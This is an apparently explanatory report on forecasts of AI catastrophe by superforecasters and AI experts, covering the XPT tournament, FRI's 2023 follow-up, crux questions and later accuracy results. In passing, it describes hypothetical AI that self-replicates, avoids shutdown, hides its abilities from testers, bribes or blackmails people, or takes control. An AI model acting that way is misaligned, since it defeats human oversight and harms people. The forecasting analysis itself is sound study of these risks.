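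The argument from military adoption requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Team 337 argued that armed forces adopt new technologies early, understand them poorly and are overconfident, so using AI in strategic planning would make nuclear war more likely over time. Team 341 described a scenario in which a military computer virus learns to improve itself, passes a test in which it must start a nuclear war, and then decides to prove itself by starting a real one on 1 May, when the enemy's parades provide cover. The general worry is easier to believe than this rather elaborate scenario, but team 342 replied that AI might make a nuclear first strike more feasible, less feasible or neither.

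Even a tiny effect of this kind would matter to the 2030 forecasts. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5%. If AI caused one in fifty of those catastrophes, that alone would account for 0.01%, which was their whole forecast for AI. They must have expected AI to start hardly any nuclear wars, or else have attributed such wars to the people who would launch the missiles.

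Team 340 made the broadest case for early risk. It argued that narrow AI, built for one kind of task, could cause a catastrophe through means that already exist, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens, or by failing inside systems that everybody depends on, such as energy, food supply and finance. Doubts about AGI do not rebut this argument, because narrow AI already existed in 2022. But narrow AI poorly explains most of the risk that the experts forecast by 2100. Their annual risk up to 2030 was about 0.044%. Even if all of that came from narrow AI and stayed constant for 78 years, it would account for only about 3.4 percentage points of their 12%. The rest must come from narrow AI becoming more dangerous as its use spreads, or from more capable AI.

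### How far AGI dates explain the gap

In the XPT, FRI asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 that AGI exists. The answers can be used to measure how much the two groups disagreed about AGI dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the medians. Dividing the ratio between the groups' catastrophe forecasts by the ratio between their AGI forecasts leaves the part of the disagreement that AGI dates don't explain.

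| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, superforecasters (27–32) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AGI, AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts' AGI figure ÷ superforecasters' | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Experts' catastrophe figure ÷ superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Ratio left unexplained | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The unexplained ratio stays between about 3 and 5, while the AGI ratio falls from 9 to almost 1 as the deadline moves later. On these figures, the experts thought powerful AI was about three to five times as dangerous as the superforecasters did, whatever the deadline, and the two groups disagreed more about 2030 because they also disagreed about whether AGI would exist by then.

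If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' AGI dates but kept their own view of the danger, their 2030 figure would have risen ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%. If they had instead kept their own dates and accepted the experts' view of the danger, it would have risen only to about 0.04%. For 2100, the view of the danger matters more. Accepting the experts' view would have raised the superforecasters' figure from 2.13% to about 10%, while accepting the experts' dates would have raised it only to about 2.5%.

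Because the two ratios multiply, comparing logarithms is a fair way to measure how much each contributes to the disagreement. The logarithm of 9 is 62% of the logarithm of 35, so differences in AGI dates account for about three-fifths of the disagreement over 2030. The same calculation gives about two-fifths for 2050 and less than a tenth for 2100.

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and Hadshar reports that the spread of their answers roughly tripled during the tournament, while the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42%. A rough check is to use the answers from all 12 to 15 experts who responded, whatever their field. Their medians were 3% for 2030, 45.5% for 2050 and 85% for 2100, almost the same as the AI experts' for the two later dates but only a third as high for 2030. With 3% in place of 9%, AGI dates account for about 31% of the disagreement over 2030,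 instead of 62%. The check is rough because it compares AGI forecasts from experts on every risk with catastrophe forecasts from AI experts alone.

Bostrom's agreement is also an odd standard. Team 343 listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the things that might prove impossible. FRI also asked a more concrete question about advanced AI, defined as one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for the nine AI experts who answered. Participants also gave a date by which they saw only a 5% chance of such a system, with medians of 2035 for superforecasters and 2029 for experts. That six-year difference matters far more to a forecast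 for 2030 than to one for 2100, which fits the pattern in the table.

However, AGI dates don't fully explain how either group spread the risk over time. The superforecasters thought AGI about 20 times as likely by 2050 as by 2030, but catastrophe 73 times as likely. The AI experts thought AGI about 5 times as likely and catastrophe about 14 times as likely. Both groups therefore put catastrophe by 2030 at about a third of what would be expected from their AGI forecasts alone. The obvious reason is that AGI that arrived in 2029 would have only a year or two to spread, gain control of anything important and kill 800 million people.

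### The survey that assumed AGI by 2070

In its survey after the tournament, FRI told participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts of extinction by AI.

| | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Ratio |
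|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Telling both groups to assume a date for AGI's arrival reduced the ratio between their risk estimates only from about 9 to 6, so they disagreed about more than when AGI would arrive. But extending the deadline by a century triples the superforecasters' estimate and hardly changes the experts', which suggests that the superforecasters expected AGI to take longer to cause a catastrophe. Part of the groups' apparent disagreement about danger by 2100 is therefore a disagreement about how soon after AGI's arrival a catastrophe would happen.

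The same survey asked how likely AGI was by 2070, and the medians were 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts. These numbers make it possible to swap the two groups' views again. The superforecasters put the risk at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, which contributes 0.13% (13% of 1%) to their total of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095% has to come from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, so the risk in those cases is about 0.11%. If the superforecasters had used the experts' 20% chance of AGI, their total would have risen only to about 0.29%. If they had kept their own 13% but used the experts' risk estimates (6% with AGI by 2070 and, by the same arithmetic, 1% without it), their total would have been about 1.65%, most of the way to the experts' 2%.

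The question quoted in Hadshar's post was about "human extinction" and did not require AI to be the cause. In the tournament, without assuming AGI, superforecasters had put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1% and experts of all kinds had put it at 6%, exactly the figures in the survey. At worst, then, assuming AGI changed nobody's forecast, and the apparent increase came from including other causes such as nuclear war and pandemics. Many respondents presumably did have AI in mind, having just been told to assume AGI, but the fourfold rise in the superforecasters' figure is not solid evidence that the assumption raised their forecasts.

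The answers about dates were shaky too. FRI didn't pay for accuracy in this survey. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some people answered before ChatGPT was released and others after. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it even odds by 2070. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. The survey's figure for AGI by 2070 was lower, at 13%, even though the date was twenty years later. This may be because the survey's definition of AGI was more demanding.

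Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century, but they disagreed about how much it would change the world. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that forecasts of economic growth showed a key mechanism behind the disagreement about risk. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. Someone who thinks society will adopt AI slowly and under regulation has reason to expect both less growth and less danger. The experts' figure is fragile, though, because it came from five people, according to Hadshar. When 23 AI experts answered the same question after the tournament, the median was 5%. The AGI figure of 9% by 2030 also rests on five answers and could be just as unstable.

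Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. This counts against differences in expected AGI dates as the main explanation, because people who expect AGI much sooner should also expect faster progress in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. McCluskey, who had argued with the sceptics for months, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become.

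The estimate of three-fifths for 2030 is therefore probably too high, and a figure between a third and a half is easier to defend. The rest of the 35-fold ratio arises because experts gave powerful AI a several times higher chance than superforecasters did of killing a tenth of humanity soon after it arrived.

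## The 2023 follow-up: similar long-run risk, expected at different dates

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller study to find out why the two sides in the XPT had disagreed so much about AI and had hardly persuaded each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts for eight weeks. FRI chose the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, from XPT participants who had put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned experts were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, all of whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. FRI began its search for this group with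 recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters didn't know the arguments for AI risk. In the 2023 follow-up, the sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both tried to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as that group did. They still disagreed, so ignorance of the arguments probably wasn't the main reason for their disagreement.

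### The forecasts for 2100

The main question was about existential catastrophe, a much stricter criterion than the death of a tenth of humanity. It meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI-designed plague that killed 90% of humanity would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilization over the next thousand years.

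The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' forecasts still did not overlap at the end, when the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments. One sceptic doubled their forecast "in light of most people being above me".

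FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which is closer to the XPT's question. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group. The concerned group's figure is about 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger, at 31 instead of 20. The concerned group was also far more worried than the XPT's AI experts, who put the chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2100 at only 12%.

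### Risk over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI added a survey about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction caused by AI, whether or not anybody intended it, and a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level. It also included a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI itself. (In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

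The concerned group's median probability that none of these things would happen in a thousand years was 60%, and the sceptics' was 70%, which leaves a 40% and a 30% chance of at least one of them. The groups were therefore fairly close on the total risk, but they spread it very differently over time. The table gives their medians for each period, and the shares and annual hazards calculated from them.

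| | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the thousand years | 8% | 10% | 82% |
| **Concerned group** | | | |
| Interval probability | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Share of total risk | 90% | 8% | 3% |
| Annual hazard | 0.56% | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| **Sceptics** | | | |
| Interval probability | 7.6% | 12% | 20% |
| Share of total risk | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Annual hazard | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.035% |

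The concerned group thought humanity would be nearly safe from AI if it got through this century, while the sceptics thought the most dangerous years would be in the 22nd. As Rosenberg and colleagues note, the sceptics spread their risk more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group did, but they still put half of it in the first 177 years. Their annual hazard after 2200 is a quarter of that in the century before.

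Adding the three periods gives practically the same total for both groups, 39% for the concerned group and almost 40% for the sceptics. The difference between 30% and 40% for the sceptics fairly indicates how rough these totals are.

### Powerful AI this century, but power much later

Both groups expected AI to become extremely capable by 2100. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, as judged by a panel of economists. The sceptics' median probability of its arrival by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

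But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. FRI's question specified that AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a change wouldn't necessarily be bad.

FRI read the sceptics' written reasons and called three of them to find out what they expected to happen in the centuries between. They thought that an AI able to do 95% of mental work would still leave many important tasks to people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They expected AI to take longer to develop physical skills, which it would need to gain control of resources, than mental ones. They also thought that training data might run out, or that people might build powerful AI but not use it widely,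 because it cost too much or they decided against it. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group. A sceptic whom FRI calls James would have given a substantially different forecast for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AI would need time to become powerful enough, more time to acquire bad goals, and a long time after that to kill everyone.

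The concerned group expected each of these steps to be much faster. They thought human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people or act through computer systems.

These answers support one explanation of the 2022 disagreement, that superforecasters placed more of the risk after 2100 than experts did. In FRI's survey after the XPT, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 raised the superforecasters' risk estimate much more than the experts'. The 2023 sceptics likewise expected a long delay between powerful AI and the worst harm it could cause. But FRI didn't ask how long before 2100 powerful AI would arrive. If the sceptics expected it in 2090 and the concerned group in 2040, part of their disagreement about risk this century would still be about arrival dates.

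The study gives only indirect evidence about 2030, because nobody in it gave a probability of existential catastrophe by then. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, which suggests that even this group expected most of the danger after 2030, as the XPT's AI experts had.

### How much of the gap is about dates

The two groups' forecasts of 30% and 40% over a thousand years cover a wider set of outcomes, as well as a longer period, than their forecasts of 0.12% and 20% by 2100. Comparing these figures therefore doesn't establish that the groups agreed about the danger and disagreed only about when it would come. Their forecasts for the wider set of outcomes by 2100 make it possible to separate the effect of changing the outcomes from the effect of extending the deadline.

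| | Sceptics | Concerned group | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the bad outcomes in 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The longer deadline matters, but how much depends on the measure. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the ratio, and widening the set of outcomes accounts for the rest. In percentage points, the wider set increases the gap, and the longer deadline then reduces it by more than half.

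The groups also had different bad outcomes in mind. Of the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100, about 6.5 percentage points come from futures in which more than half of humanity is still alive but well-being is very low. Extinction and a halving of the population together add about one point. The concerned group's medians for the same two outcomes add up to about 20 points, most of it from AI killing everyone on purpose (12%, against the sceptics' 0.02%). So for deaths on a scale near the XPT's threshold, the concerned group's forecast for this century was still about 20 times the sceptics'.

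Nobody asked the sceptics how their 12% for the 22nd century and 20% for the years after it were divided between death and misery. If the proportions stayed the same as before 2100, only about 4 points of their 30% would involve extinction or a halving of the population. The share is probably higher, because many of their reasons for doubting extinction were about lack of time. One sceptic, whom FRI calls Blake, put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2% or below but mentioned giving 4% for extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform. Blake reported that other superforecasters there also gave far higher figures for 2200, but those forecasts may have included causes other than AI.

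FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap by 2100 doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general. Replacing one or two of the 11 people in a group could move a median like 2450 by centuries. Many participants called their long-range forecasts very speculative, and most evidence that people can forecast at all comes from questions that resolve within two years.

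### Warning shots before 2030

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. They and FRI came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of these and about an hour on four.

Two of the questions were about disasters much smaller than an AI catastrophe. "Warning shot" asked whether an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. "Escalating warning shots" required two events. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage, also within three days. While participants were working on the hour-long version, FRI clarified that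 a terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous, but that drone attacks in Ukraine wouldn't, because similar violence could have happened without AI. Falls in share prices didn't count as damage.

| | Chance by 2030 | Existential risk by 2100 if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning shot** | | | |
| Concerned group | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
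| **Escalating warning shots, ten minutes** | | | |
| Concerned group | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Sceptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| **Escalating warning shots, one hour** | | | |
| Concerned group | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

Nearly any escalation would also count as a warning shot, so the ten-minute answers imply that the concerned group expected an escalation in about half of the futures with a warning shot, and the sceptics in only about one in fifteen. This fits the sceptics' belief that people would react to the first disaster in time to prevent a worse one. James compared humanity to an immune system and argued that an AI doing something bad wasn't enough to justify a higher forecast, because it would also provoke a response.

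In the ten-minute version, two escalating disasters would have raised the concerned group's median forecast to 37%, but after an hour's thought, the group said they would lower it to 17%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some presumably thought such disasters would frighten governments into acting, and others that they would prove AI was already out of control. The sceptics moved more consistently. Two escalating disasters would have raised their forecast about thirteenfold, but only to 1.3%.

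### The value of information

A question about a disaster that would greatly change a forecast isn't very useful if the disaster almost certainly won't happen. FRI therefore ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast, given how likely each answer is.

Write p for the present forecast and q for the forecast after learning an answer. FRI measures the distance between them as

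d(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is how much the forecaster's logarithmic score improves on average by switching from p to q, if q is right. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The value of information is the average of d for the two possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast will rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. (This is consistent with her current forecast, since 35% of 28% plus 65% of 15.7% is 20%.) With logarithms to base 10, d is 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

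That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI divides it by the value of the best possible question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's forecast would then have a 20% chance of rising to 100% and an 80% chance of falling to 0%, which gives a value of about 0.217. Alice's question is therefore worth about 2% of perfect knowledge, even though either answer would move her forecast by several percentage points. The concerned group's best questions for 2030 were worth about as much. "Warning shot" was worth 0.41% to the median concerned participant and 0.01% to the median sceptic.

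Both groups learned most from questions about people like themselves. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates, a question from which the median sceptic learned nothing. Participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only for a good reason, rather than planning to copy them.

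Milestones in AI's abilities were mostly poor cruxes. For example, FRI asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The sceptics put the probability at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, but neither group expected the result to change its risk forecast much. The sceptics' median risk was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

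### The question that would close 5% of the gap

The crux that would bring the groups closest together concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. FRI asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The concerned group's median probability was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%.

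FRI illustrates the effect with the pair of participants whose result was the median of all 121 possible pairs. Blake, the sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. FRI combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, which makes the expected gap once the result is known about 21.7 points, one point less than before. FRI's own measure, which uses logarithms, gives a reduction of 5.35%.

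The two sides would therefore most likely move only slightly closer, with the concerned group becoming a little less worried because nothing alarming had happened. If METR did find the abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. One member of the concerned group, whom FRI calls Ume, would respond to such a finding by lowering their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that only an AI with good intentions would openly demonstrate such abilities to its testers.

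A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect to change much by 2030, because anyone who saw more than a one-in-ten chance of later moving to 1% would already have to be above 0.1%. The concerned group's forecast could change more, but most of the years in which it expected danger come after 2030, so a quiet decade would be only weak evidence against its view. The groups may also picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI will take "resists shutdown" to mean a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory test that meets the definition on a technicality.

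The 5% applies to one question at a time. FRI didn't ask how participants' forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together, which could move them much further. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some of them lowered their forecasts considerably during the study because politicians had begun to pay attention. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

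A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought the sceptics' refusal to change their views was itself evidence. The reader reasoned that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds, it is probably too weak to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. Another reader suggested that the concerned group needs long arguments because it predicts a break with history, while the sceptics can point out that nothing of the kind has happened before. Both points are reasonable, but a lack of precedents is better evidence about the next few years than about the next few centuries, over which the sceptics themselves saw considerable risk.

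### A search for better signs

FRI's participants may not have thought of the right questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better ones by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee named plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. FRI turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each would change their own estimates.

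The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but the best of them was only 3.55% as informative as perfect knowledge would be. That question was whether AI systems would take away people's ordinary rights on a large scale in some country by 2030. Examples include freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year, preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movements of more than 3% of residents for three months. Such an event could happen without any deaths, and it is closer to the loss of control that the 2023 participants dated to 2045 or 2450 than to the disasters in "Warning shot".

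The most informative question, at 6.34%, was about AI causing deaths on a large scale by 2050 and people failing to respond effectively. These percentages are averages of eight people's answers, which one or two high answers can pull up, so they aren't directly comparable with the medians from the 2023 study.

McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that superforecasters would learn most from concrete harm caused by AI, while experts cared more about how capable AI had become and whether its developers had given it safe goals. If so, a decade in which AI became far more capable without doing much damage could push the two groups further apart. But all the experts in the study were very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference may come from their views on the risk rather than their training.

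## What the first resolved questions showed in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI, but none was about an AI catastrophe. The AI questions are still relevant to the 2030 risk figures, because those figures depended partly on how fast forecasters expected AI to improve.

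### The AI questions

Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, ten years before the median superforecaster expected. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

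| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

AI did better than either group expected on all four questions. That the errors all ran in the same direction suggests a mistake more strongly than the low probabilities alone, because someone who spreads their belief evenly over ten ranges of scores will give 10% to whichever one occurs.

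The four results are far from independent, because general improvements in language models lay behind all of them. It is therefore safer to count them as one broad surprise, which favours the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only independent results would justify that.

Professional superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Forecasters did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. In Steinhardt's contests, however, AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, whereas in the XPT the experts did better. Expertise alone therefore doesn't explain the XPT result. The XPT's experts had volunteered for a long tournament on existential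 risk, which may have attracted people who already took rapid progress seriously.

### Accuracy across all the subjects

Although the experts did better on AI, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores overall, the Forecasting Research Institute found. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. By comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

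Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The same pattern would appear if specialists were simply enthusiastic about their own subjects and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. The four AI results are therefore weaker evidence of the experts' insight than they would seem without the climate results.

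Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence for the trend rule. FRI attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

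Such questions are a poor test of who can forecast a rare disaster. Suppose that ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is about a 60% chance that none of them happens, and then someone who answered 0% every time will outscore someone who gave the correct 5%. Similarly, the no-change rule always predicts no AI catastrophe, so it will score very well until one happens.

FRI also compared participants' accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for all the risks, so participants who had done well so far were about as worried as the others. Accuracy and beliefs about risk could still be related, because luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions and pulls any measured correlation towards zero. If skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would appear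 as about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. Skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may also have little to do with skill at forecasting AI.

### Whether the 2030 risk figures should rise

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 was almost impossible, partly because they doubted that AI able to cause one would exist by then. AI has since improved faster than both they and the experts expected, so both groups now have a reason to raise their estimates.

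How much the figures should rise depends on the chance that AGI exists by 2030 and on how likely a catastrophe would then be. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 0.01% chance of AI catastrophe by then. If all the risk came from AGI, these forecasts imply about a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 given AGI. The experts' corresponding forecasts of 9% and 0.35% imply about 3.9%. The table shows the risk by 2030 for other probabilities of AGI.

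| Chance of AGI by 2030 | Risk on the superforecasters' view of the danger | Risk on the experts' view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 9% | 0.09% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 3.9% |

Someone who started by trusting both groups' AGI dates equally would put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5%. Evidence favouring the experts by 3 to 1 would raise this to 7%. If AGI were as dangerous as the superforecasters think, the risk of catastrophe would then be only 0.07%, though that is seven times their actual forecast. The chance of AGI by 2030 could be higher than the experts' 9%, because AI also progressed faster than they forecast. But even if AGI by 2030 were certain, the risk of catastrophe would be only 1% to 4%.

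These figures would be too low if AGI arrived early enough to leave several years for a catastrophe to happen. The same division for 2050 gives a 3.6% chance of catastrophe using the superforecasters' medians and 11% using the experts'. The right-hand column is especially rough because the experts' AGI medians come from only five people.

But an AI can win a mathematics medal without having the means to kill 800 million people, or any tendency to try. Superforecasters have distinguished capability from catastrophic risk even when they thought AGI fairly likely. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares his estimates with those of superforecasters who assessed each step of his argument. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 but only a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, compared with his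 5%.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith differed most over the later steps. If people deployed AI that sought power in unintended ways, the superforecasters put the chance of very costly failures at 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. They put the chance that such failures would grow until humanity lost control at 5%, compared with his 40%, and the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe at 40%, compared with his 95%. The superforecasters' separate figures are only rough, because multiplying these three gives 0.5%, already below the 1% they gave for the whole argument. But the largest disagreement is clearly over whether AI could take control.

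If those superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would multiply by at most 2.5, because they had given AGI a 40% chance. The XPT superforecasters' estimate for 2030 could multiply by 100, because they had given AGI only a 1% chance. News of faster progress can therefore raise forecasts with near deadlines by a much larger factor, though from a much lower base.

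The AI experts expected faster progress and were less surprised by the four results, but they had still put the risk by 2030 at only 0.35%. Their forecast counts against the view that the results make an early catastrophe likely. It does little to support the superforecasters' 0.01%, since adopting the better-informed group's forecast would mean multiplying that figure by 35.

The risk of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 has fallen slightly as time has passed. By December 2026, nearly four of the eight years to that date had passed without one. If forecasters had spread their risk evenly over those years, almost half of it would now be gone. If, as is more likely, they expected the danger to grow as AI improved, most of it remains. Either way, the reduction is much smaller than the ninefold increase that would come from adopting the experts' AGI dates.

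### Later forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after these surprises. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts Todd scored, including two he made himself as a member of the LEAP panel.

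| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
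| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

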